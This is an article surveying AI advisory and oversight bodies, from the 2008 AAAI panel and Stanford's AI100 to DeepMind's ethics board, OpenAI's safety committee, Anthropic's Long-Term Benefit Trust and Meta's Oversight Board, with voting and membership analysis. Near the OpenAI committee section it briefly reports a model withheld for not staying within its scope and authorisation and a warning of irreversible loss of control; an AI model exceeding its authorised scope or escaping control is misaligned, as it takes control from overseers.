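# Advisory and planning groups for advanced AI

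## What these groups are and where they came from

An advisory group on advanced AI is a small body of experts that studies how AI systems are likely to affect society and advises the people who build or regulate them, but does not make the decisions. The host is the company, government or institution that sets up the group and receives its advice. The mandate is the host's written statement of what the group should do, what it may see and whom it reports to. AI researchers were setting up such groups well before chatbots. Their learned society convened one in 2008, Google reportedly promised an ethics board when it bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014, and Stanford University launched a hundred-year series of expert panels in December 2014.

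Advanced AI means AI systems at or beyond the current frontier of capability, including those that developers expect next. The frontier moves, so the term covers different systems at different times. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told an interviewer that he was setting up an ethics board inside Google and that his researchers were still playing Atari games, according to 9to5Google.

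Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding idea, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation by the journalist Hal Hodson, describes AGI as a hypothetical program that performs intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its 2008 panel about "human-level" abilities "along a variety of dimensions", and about systems that go beyond them. That is a looser test, since a machine can reach the human level on some dimensions and fall short on the rest. The wording matters when a group's powers begin only once AGI exists, which is reportedly what DeepMind's founders negotiated.

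### Four kinds of host

Sorting the groups by host makes sense because the host largely determines what members see, what they earn and who has to listen to them.

An external council advises a company and includes none of its employees. Google's short-lived 2019 council is a well-known example. An internal planning unit does similar work with the company's own staff, like the Anthropic Institute at the AI developer Anthropic. Universities and learned societies appoint independent panels, such as the Study Panel that produces Stanford's report every five years. Governments and international organisations appoint expert bodies, such as the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI.

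A developer's employees can examine a system before its release, but the developer can reassign them. No AI company can close a university panel, though such a panel works mostly from published evidence.

Some groups fit more than one of these categories. Hassabis called DeepMind's ethics board "an internal board", while a company spokesperson said it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI. Both remarks appear in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, which The Guardian published three years after Google bought DeepMind.

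### Foreseeing, advising and overseeing

A group may foresee effects, advise on a decision or oversee conduct. Hosts often run these jobs together, although each needs different powers.

A group can predict how AI will affect employment or security without having authority over anyone, but it needs information, time and permission to publish findings that its host dislikes.

An advisory group's advice on a decision, such as whether to release an AI system, needs to arrive before the decision is made. The group therefore needs early notice, and someone with the power to decide must be required to read its advice.

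Oversight means checking whether the host follows its own rules. Members need access to records that the host might prefer to keep private, and a way to act when they find a breach. They might have the right to publish their findings, or the right to make binding decisions, which the host has agreed in advance to carry out. A group that can make binding decisions is no longer purely advisory.

DeepMind's health division had one of the milder oversight panels. The Guardian reported that the panel first met in June 2016, planned to meet four times a year and was to issue an annual statement. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder behind it, said that members would have no contract or pay and would be free to speak publicly, which was their main way to hold the division to account.

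The main ethics board's role was less clear. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google had promised a neutral board to "oversee and consult" on the company's operations, which are two different roles. Two years after the sale, Hassabis said the board's purpose for the time being was to educate its own members.

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett found only limited work on how to design these boards in practice, and no discussion of how particular design choices could help reduce risks from AI.

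### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures while he was president of AAAI, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants including the chairs, nearly all of them AI researchers. AAAI asked them to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, the value of guidelines for research, and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. It also asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long term, which suggests that it expected some of those anxieties to be unfounded.

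*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, describes a panel with three subgroups, which studied the pace and control of AI over the long term, shorter-term challenges, and ethical and legal questions. Members talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, at the end of February 2009. The chairs chose the place mainly because they liked it, but also because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs acknowledged that the biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI scientists in 2009 openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

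The long-term subgroup considered the "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers might begin to design more intelligent computers. Overall, the panel was sceptical of this and of any large-scale loss of control, but members still wanted more research on how to verify the range of behaviours of complex systems. Some also wanted a clearer definition of the explosion. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

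The other two subgroups dealt with nearer-term issues. One called for work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on malicious use, including malware that learns about its victims. The other considered who is liable when an autonomous system causes costly damage, and how people are affected when machines display feelings the machines do not have.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found outside warnings too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their views, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

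The short-term concerns that the AAAI panel listed in 2009 are still relevant. In 2026 Stanford's panel named cybersecurity as a major area of AI risk and warned about toys and chatbots that simulate affection for children. The AAAI panel's reassurance about the long term has proved less reliable, at least as a guide to how soon people would need to worry, though the evidence in 2009 did point to slow progress and nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion will happen. The panel's weakness was that AAAI had asked people who built AI to judge fears that came mostly from people who didn't, and they concluded that the fears were exaggerated.

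### Stanford's One Hundred Year Study

According to AI100's own website, Horvitz found that the questions raised by the 2008–09 AAAI panel were too large to settle in a single study, so he proposed a programme that would last a century. Stanford accepted in 2014. His memo for the project, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), traces the project's roots to the panel and its three groups. Slides that AI100 presented in 2015 label this the donors' "Framing Memo", so Horvitz was helping to fund the study as well as framing its questions.

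A rotating Standing Committee works with a faculty director at Stanford and frames the questions. Every five years it recruits a separate Study Panel to answer them. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) dates the launch to December 2014 and the first report to September 2016. Barbara Grosz chaired the first Standing Committee and Peter Stone the first Study Panel. Both had sat on the AAAI panel, as had Sheila McIlraith, who now chairs the Standing Committee.

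By the second report, in September 2021, there were 12 standing questions and two more from workshops. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) lists four intended audiences: the general public, industry, government and AI researchers.

The third report, 127 pages from a panel under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, came out on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The panel answered the standing questions again and compared developments with the 2021 assessments. This design is valuable because a later panel can check an earlier one. In *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, Smith (2026) lists as one of the panel's main points that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026. The panel also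 wrote that risks once seen as pure science fiction were now emerging. Seventeen years earlier, a predecessor panel had advised scientists to reassure the public about such risks.

The format has two weaknesses. First, the field can change a lot in the five years between reports. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the second report, and no Study Panel reported again for another four years. Second, the reports are addressed to everyone, so nobody is obliged to respond. The 2026 panel asked people to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision, and Infobae's writer expected companies to be less receptive to that recommendation than to any other.

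### The DeepMind ethics board

The AAAI panel and the Stanford study are publicly documented, but there is almost no public record of the board that Google promised in 2014, and accounts of it rely heavily on anonymous sources.

On 26 January 2014, The Information cited two people familiar with the deal as saying that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* called the board a reported condition of the sale. The closest thing to confirmation from a named person came from Tallinn, who told The Guardian that he had not been privy to the details but that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer was not the highest and DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. Reports put the price between $500 million and $600 million.

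Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed but refused to say who sat on it or what it discussed. Hassabis said in January 2016 that the board had met and that nothing major enough to announce had come up.

Hodson's investigation suggested a possible reason for the quiet. A person familiar with the transaction told him that a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology "whenever it may be created". A second source said that all three founders had seats on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement. If this account is right, the board was much more than an advisory group, because it could make binding decisions about the most valuable thing its host might ever own. But that power would begin only once someone had ruled that AGI existed, and until then the board might have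 had little to decide.

The founders later sought more independence from Google through other legal structures, including one used by non-profit groups. Google's parent company ended those talks in April 2021. Relaying a Wall Street Journal story, Singh (2021) wrote in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. This was very different from the neutral board Tallinn remembered, whatever the 2014 contract contained.

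### Why hosts want them, and why members join

The reason hosts give most readily for setting up these groups is that they lack expertise. DeepMind's spokesperson said the company wanted people with long experience of ethical questions in other sciences, and conceded that bringing them up to date on AI took a lot of time. A host therefore has to put work into a new group of outsiders before it gets any advice from them.

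Public pressure over AI predates the current boom. Some members of the AAAI panel believed they were meeting amid a sense of urgency among non-experts, fed by a book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity." Experts and the public still differ in their views of AI. Infobae cites Pew Research Center figures in which 56% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

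DeepMind's health work needed sensitive patient data, which created legal risk. Hodson wrote that Suleyman set up the review panel for that reason. The British information commissioner later found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in handling such data.

Some hosts also believe that very large changes are close, or at least that preparation has to start early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended DeepMind's board by arguing for early preparation, and compared waiting to leaving all the work for the night before an exam. Groups can form without this belief. AAAI convened its panel when researchers in the field thought progress was slow, and Stanford's president, John Hennessy, said the university's record in AI and mix of disciplines made it feel "obliged and qualified" to host the hundred-year study.

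A host gains knowledge it lacks and may gain credibility. According to Tallinn, the promise of an ethics board helped Google acquire DeepMind, which could have sold for more. The potential gain in credibility also raises suspicions of ethics washing, which means using an ethics body to improve a host's reputation without changing what the host does. DeepMind's leaders invited this suspicion when they cited the board as one way of setting an example on ethics and then declined to name any of its members. Outsiders can't rule out ethics washing when a board is secret, though the secrecy doesn't prove it.

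Members may be paid, though those on Suleyman's panel were not. They also gain standing, a chance to influence decisions, and access to plans that the public cannot see. That access can be very valuable. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong quotes Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* on a DeepMind safety board meeting at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and later backed the founding of a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis believed they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

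## Fixing the group's task, powers and place in the organisation

Before a host invites members, it has to decide what the group will do, how much power the group will have, and whether it will be inside or outside the organisation. Accounts of DeepMind's ethics board disagree on all three points, which is one reason outsiders cannot say whether the board worked.

In 2023, Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier turned these decisions into a framework for designing an AI ethics board. They ask what the board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and what resources it needs. Under each question they list options, give examples from existing boards, and reason about how each option would affect the board's ability to reduce risk. They did not test whether boards with a particular feature prevent more harm than boards without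 it, and they say that most of the choices depend heavily on context.

### Six possible tasks

The framework lists six responsibilities: advising the board of directors, overseeing the release of models and research, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethics principles, and serving as a contact for whistleblowers. A group can take on several of them, and the list is not presented as complete.

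Advising the directors is the broadest task. Directors often work part-time and depend on managers for information, so a second source is useful to them. The group could comment on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships with armed forces, or new investors who might care more about profit than safety. But it usually cannot force the directors to do anything, so it needs direct access to them, and they have to be willing to act on its advice.

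Overseeing releases puts the group closer to the point where harm can begin. Members could write a general policy, for example that the company offers powerful models through an online interface it controls instead of publishing their files. They could also review individual releases, much as a university's review board examines experiments on human subjects. Research papers may need the same review, because some findings help people who want to cause harm.

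A group that supports risk assessments might look for hazards missing from the company's list, try to get around a safety filter, or hire outside testers. Schuett warns that if the company's own teams expect the group to catch their mistakes, they may test less carefully, and a part-time group may only have time for a quick check.

Reviewing risk management means examining procedures, such as whether staff follow the company's safety policies and whether those policies work. A company that already has an internal audit department gains less from such a review. The work also takes a lot of time and requires expertise that most ethics board members lack.

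Companies' ethics principles tend to be vague. An engineer cannot tell from Google's principle "be socially beneficial" whether to release a model that people could easily misuse. An advisory group could rule on such cases. Its rulings will have more influence if the principles are public and employees care about them. Otherwise the group's work can turn into ethics washing.

The whistleblowing role is the most delicate. An engineer who finds a serious flaw but fears being fired for reporting it could tell the group, which could then go to the directors. This only works if employees know about the group and trust it, and at least one member has experience with such cases. The authors think the role is very promising but could easily make things worse.

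Forecasting how advanced AI will affect society is not one of the six, though it could inform advice to the directors or a risk assessment. A host that wants forecasts should probably make forecasting a separate task in the mandate, with its own staff time, because a group that has to review a release next week is unlikely to set aside time to think about the next decade.

### Inside or outside the company

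In the framework, an external board is a separate legal entity, such as a non-profit, that works for the company under a contract. An internal board is a team or committee of the company's employees.

The main argument for an external board is independence. Its members do not depend on the company's managers for promotion, so they can more easily put the public's interest first. A contract can also oblige the company to follow the board's decisions, which makes the company's commitment more believable. One external board could serve several companies and build expertise that none of them would pay for alone.

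The main argument for an internal board is that its members are better informed. Employees know whom to ask, hear about plans early and understand how the company really works. Outsiders rely on public material and whatever the company decides to share, and they take longer to make sense of it. However, senior managers can disband an internal board whenever they like, and its members are more exposed to retaliation if they recommend something unpopular.

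A host can reduce this trade-off but not remove it. Schuett suggests that some members act as liaisons, attending meetings of research teams or the directors to learn more about what is going on. But a liaison who spends every week with a team may start to see things the team's way.

A council made up of outsiders may still have no legal existence apart from the company that appointed it. Google shut down its 2019 council a week after announcing it, without having to dissolve a separate entity. According to the framework, few companies are likely to set up a truly separate board, because doing so would reduce their control.

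### OpenAI's AGI Readiness team

One OpenAI team's history shows both sides of the trade-off. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first in policy research and finally as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, a job he described as advising its executives and board.

Brundage announced his departure in October 2024 in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He distinguished between OpenAI's and the world's readiness to manage increasingly powerful AI, and wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether OpenAI and the world were on track to be ready in time as a separate question.

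He gave three reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most. First, he had no time for some research he thought important, and OpenAI's limits on what staff could publish had become too much for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. Second, he wanted to be less biased, and knew that people discount policy ideas from someone with a financial stake in the industry. Third, he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what he thought the company needed to do.

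Two of Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI came from being an employee, so a better manager could not have removed them. None of his reasons amounts to a complaint that OpenAI ignored him. He accepted that he would lose access to some information about the newest systems, but thought there was plenty of public information to justify a sense of urgency. Public information may well be enough for policy research, but it would not be enough for someone who has to judge an unreleased model.

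OpenAI broke up the team when Brundage left. He said its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest went to various teams. He was also handing over some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new Mission Alignment team.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded that team too, moving its seven employees to other teams and giving Achiam the title of chief futurist. Achiam said his goal was to support OpenAI's mission "by studying how the world will change", in a blog post quoted in Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. Five months later, he was leaving OpenAI. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), summarising a Wired report, says he told staff that no single incident had prompted the decision and that he planned to keep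 working on safe AI outside the major labs. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed his exit among several from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams.

Over 21 months, the part of the readiness work that went to Achiam passed from one team to another, and then perhaps to a single post, whose holder left. Fast-growing companies often reorganise, and the economists may have done better under a chief economist. But no outside party had the power to object to any of these changes.

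Outsiders can struggle to find out whether an internal unit still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Advice and binding decisions

A company and a separate board can agree in a contract that the board's decisions are binding, and can set penalties for ignoring them. Even then, as Schuett notes, the board cannot make the company obey. The worst legal consequence is liability under the contract, which a rich company might choose to accept. The contract could also let the company's directors override a decision, for instance if their majority against it is as large as the board's majority for it. It is very difficult or impossible to make an internal board's decisions binding.

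The framework suggests that a board with binding powers would probably be more effective, and that setting one up would be a more credible sign of commitment. It also says that many companies would probably refuse, and that the law may limit how much power a company can give away. A powerful board also raises the problem of who oversees it.

A group that only advises can still apply pressure. Members can publish their advice or threaten to resign, and employees or shareholders may support them. All of these depend on people outside the group learning what it recommended.

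Microsoft's Aether committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) is purely advisory. It advises the company's leadership on the opportunities and challenges of AI. When the framework appeared in 2023, the committee had 20 members and regularly invited engineers to its working groups. Because the company gives up no control by asking its opinion, such a committee can discuss almost anything, but its influence depends on whether senior people respect its members.

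### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than Aether, and gained it in stages. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading the committee, so he was helping to check the company he ran.

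This arrangement lasted less than four months. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman was no longer a member.

The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across both organisations. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) goes further, saying the committee has final authority over the release of new models. That would let it delay a release, which is much more than giving advice. Because this power comes from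 the Foundation's control of the company, the committee doesn't need the kind of contract the framework describes. It is also less separate from the business than an external board would be, because Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit, he has a seat on its own board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards. The Foundation also says that in his government role he will recuse himself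 from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, quotes a statement in which Christiano saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

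The committee's own work is hard to judge that way. Later in September OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that somebody at OpenAI could stop a release, but Jain's explanation leaves open whether the committee ordered the decision, approved it or merely heard about it.

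### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose some of the company's directors but do not rule on releases. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public mission and the interests of people the company affects. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company added the Trust to this standard form and gave the trustees a special class of shares, Class T, with the power to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The number depended on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

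The current rules appear in the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in autumn 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the Trust should have five trustees and holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's seven co-founders control another special share, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

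The Trust's majority looks less secure once the seats are counted. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-edited news digest, the Trust elects three directors directly and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust also nominates a seventh, but appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. If the digest is right, the trustees can fill three seats by themselves and need the founders' cooperation for the fourth, which would give them a majority. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, will sit on the nominating committee.

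The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, either. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they can act only through the directors they appoint. The Trust may therefore shape the company's direction over several years, but it is a poor way to stop a release planned for next week. Anthropic says that the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of advanced AI, which is a quicker but weaker way to influence decisions.

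Critics disagree about how much the Trust could achieve in a serious dispute. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic while they stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to take over once enough founders have left, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

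In November 2023, OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. He may be right, but OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and that power did not protect them from people who could leave or withdraw their support.

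### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram and can overturn the company's own decisions. When Schuett surveyed the field in 2023, it was the only ethics board in practice with binding powers.

Meta set up its Oversight Board through two legal entities, a trust and a limited liability company. Meta funds the trust and appoints the trustees. The trust funds the company, which the trustees manage. The trustees also appoint the board's members, who work under contract to the company, not to Meta. Meta funds the trust several years in advance, so it cannot easily punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the next year's budget, which was $20 million a year when the framework appeared. Meta still has indirect influence because it chose the trustees.

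The Oversight Board is legally the strongest of the four bodies and has the narrowest task. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta very little, while blocking a new AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars. Meta's willingness to accept binding rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would accept them on releases. The board does show that a willing company can limit its own power, and how it might do so.

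### Votes and vetoes

Voting rules determine how many members can stop a decision. Suppose a group has eight members, as Google's 2019 council did, and counts votes as a share of its full membership.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Members who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 4 |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 8 | 1 |

In a group of eight, a simple majority is more than half, or five votes, so a motion fails on a four-four split unless the chair has a casting vote. A two-thirds majority is six votes, because two-thirds of eight is 5.33. If a decision needs *k* votes out of *n*, then *n − k + 1* members can block it.

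Schuett warns that a very high voting threshold could bias a board towards inaction. The effect depends on what members vote on. Suppose a group of eight decides by a two-thirds majority. If the company needs the group's approval to release a model, three cautious members can stop the release. If the company can go ahead unless the group objects, six members have to agree to stop the release, so three who favour it can see it through. A host that worries mainly about dangerous releases should therefore require approval, although a few stubborn members can then hold up a harmless product, and managers may start looking for ways around the group.

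The quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote, also affects how few people can commit the group. Meta's Oversight Board decides by a majority of the members present. If a group of eight did the same with a quorum of five, three members could commit the whole group. If it instead required a majority of all its members, and only five were present, all five would have to agree. That quorum would also let any four members block a vote by staying away.

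If two of the eight members have a conflict of interest and must abstain, a simple majority of the full membership still requires five votes, now out of six, so two members can block a decision. If the group counts only the votes cast, four are enough to pass a decision and three are needed to block it. The second rule is better for a group whose members have many ties to the industry, because under the first every abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

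The group's powers don't help if it cannot meet in time. A group that meets only when the company invites it cannot respond to an emergency the company wants to keep quiet. Meta's Oversight Board gives members at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, but only two days' notice of a remote one, and even less in an imminent emergency.

A purely advisory group can worry less about voting thresholds. It can report that five members favoured a delay and three did not, and give each side's reasons. This is often more useful to a decision-maker than a compromise that all eight could sign.

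### What a mandate should contain

The framework and the cases above suggest the following clauses. Few hosts will accept all of them, but a prospective member can use the list to see which are missing.

1. The group's tasks, in order of priority, and any subjects that are off limits. If the host wants forecasts, the mandate should give them their own time and staff.
2. The events that oblige the host to consult the group, such as a planned release, in terms that the group can check for itself. A trigger such as "when AGI exists" needs a definition and a named person or body to apply it.
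3. The group's power over each kind of decision, whether that is to advise, delay or veto, and who can override it, by what majority and with what public explanation.
4. What happens if the group has not reached a decision by the deadline. Silence should not count as approval by accident.
5. The person or committee that receives the group's advice, preferably among the directors, along with the group's access to information and the host's duty to reply.
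6. The majority required, whether it applies to all members or only those voting, the quorum, the treatment of abstentions, and whether the chair can break a tie.
7. How many members it takes to call an urgent meeting, and at how much notice. The host's consent should not be necessary.
8. How members join and leave, with a rule that nobody can remove them for the substance of their advice.
9. The right to publish advice and dissenting opinions, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and for information that could help people cause harm.
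10. A budget that the host commits several years in advance.
11. Who can change the mandate or close the group, how much notice they must give, and who takes over unfinished work. An internal unit needs this clause most, because its host can otherwise reassign the staff and drop the work without telling anyone.

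## Choosing, paying and replacing members

A good mandate cannot make up for badly chosen members. Schuett argues that most of an ethics board's value depends on its members, and that the wrong first appointments can threaten the board's survival. In 2019, for example, a dispute over appointments to Google's advisory council ended the council before its first meeting.

### Who appoints

Somebody other than the group has to choose its first members. A company's directors can do this themselves, as they did when Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, set up an ethics board for its AI products in 2018. Meta gave the job to a temporary formation committee when it set up its Oversight Board. Schuett thinks a committee is often better, because choosing members well takes time and expertise.

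After that, groups usually pick their own new members. This protects their independence, since a host that fills every vacancy can gradually change a group's direction. But members may recruit people like themselves. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's first members suggested new ones and the existing board ratified them. Some members worried that the board was perpetuating itself, so in April 2019 they discussed a more orderly way to nominate people. At Meta's Oversight Board, a committee of members reviews each candidate's qualifications and runs a background check.

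### Invitation, nomination and open call

Most company councils fill their seats by invitation, which is quick and lets the host look for the skills it lacks. But hosts tend to invite people they already know, and the people they most need may refuse. Axon invited members of civil liberties and racial justice groups to join its board. Most declined, and critics published an open letter objecting to the board's composition and working principles.

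Governments choose the members of the expert advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment of the risks of advanced AI. The panel advises the report's chair on its content, and members promote the findings in their own countries. The British government lists 33 seats on the panel, one for each of the 30 countries invited to the UK's AI Safety Summit and one each for the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In July 2025, Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone.

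When governments nominate members, the host can't fill the panel with its allies, and a government may find it harder to dismiss a report that its nominee helped to write. However, nobody controls the mix of skills. Brazil, Chile, China and India sent academics, Japan sent the chief technology officer of Sony Group, and the United States sent a lawyer from its Department of Commerce. Judging by their job titles, about two-thirds of the 31 people named worked for governments, public agencies or international organisations. A civil servant on such a panel may find it awkward to contradict a minister, even if they know a lot about AI.

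In an open call, the host publishes its criteria and anyone can apply. This could find good candidates the host has never heard of, and published criteria make appointments easier to defend. It also means more work for the host, and it favours people with the time and confidence to apply. Someone still has to choose among the applicants, so an open call doesn't by itself make the selection independent. Meta's Oversight Board has a partly open process, in which members of the public can suggest candidates.

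A host could combine the routes. It could invite specialists for a few seats that need rare technical knowledge, and advertise the rest.

### Size, expertise and time

Schuett found that most boards have between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can handle more cases and include a wider range of people. Smaller boards make it easier for members to discuss cases and get to know each other, but a single conflict of interest matters more, because one compromised member is an eighth of a group of eight and less than a twentieth of a group of 22. Boards with more work should generally have more members.

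Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also need some senior people, because directors are more likely to take them seriously. Junior people often do the work, though. Well-known members can add glamour, which the host may use for publicity.

Few experts can give a group much time. Schuett found no external board that seemed to require full-time work. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time, roughly 15 to 20 hours a week according to the framework. Google wanted far less from its council. Bryson (2019), a member, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that they were going to spend a whole day testing a proposed policy on face recognition, and that this was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, which implies a total of four days at most.

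Axon's board held two full meetings a year, typically for two days each. At first, Axon's staff used much of this time to present products, leaving little for discussion. After the members complained, Axon started sending briefings and short videos in advance. The board also formed a subcommittee on face recognition that could talk regularly by phone. A host that can get only a few days a year from its experts should pay staff to prepare the meetings.

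The table compares six groups. Sizes are those at the date given.

| Group | Members | Fields | Who appoints | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (2019) | 8 | Privacy, mathematics, language technology, drones, AI ethics, public policy, philosophy, diplomacy | Google | No figure in the announcement |
| Axon's AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) | 11 | AI, privacy, policing, civil liberties, public policy | Axon at first, then the board ratified new members | $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting |
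| Meta's Oversight Board (2023) | 22 | Mixed, with required geographic diversity | A formation committee at first, then a committee of members selects | Reportedly a six-figure salary |
| Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council (2025) | 10 | Economics | Anthropic | At least one member unpaid |
| Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council (2025) | 11 | Politics, defence, intelligence, nuclear security, law | Anthropic | No figure in the announcement |
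| Expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | 31, with 2 seats vacant | Computer science, science policy, government | 30 states, the UN, the EU and the OECD | No figure in the list of members |

### What pay buys

Axon's board published unusually clear figures. Each member could receive $5,000 a year and a further $5,000 for each of the two full meetings:

$5,000 + (2 × $5,000) = $15,000 a member

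11 × $15,000 = $165,000 for the whole board

This is a maximum, because some members did not accept the honorarium and not everyone attended every meeting. Others gave the money to charity. Axon also covered travel and paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University School of Law, towards the cost of staffing the board and preparing its report.

The members thought the payments were appropriate because the work could take a lot of time. Schuett similarly argues that an unpaid seat is reasonable only if the duties are light, and that nobody could fill a full-time board without salaries. Pay also affects who can afford to join, since a professor with a university salary can work four unpaid days a year more easily than someone who runs a small community organisation.

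One argument against paying members is that they will hesitate to criticise whoever pays them. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, took no money for his seat on Anthropic's economic council. Hendrick (2025) reports in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* that he did this to maintain his independence as a researcher. But an unpaid adviser can still depend on a company for other things, such as data that no one else has or the prestige of being asked.

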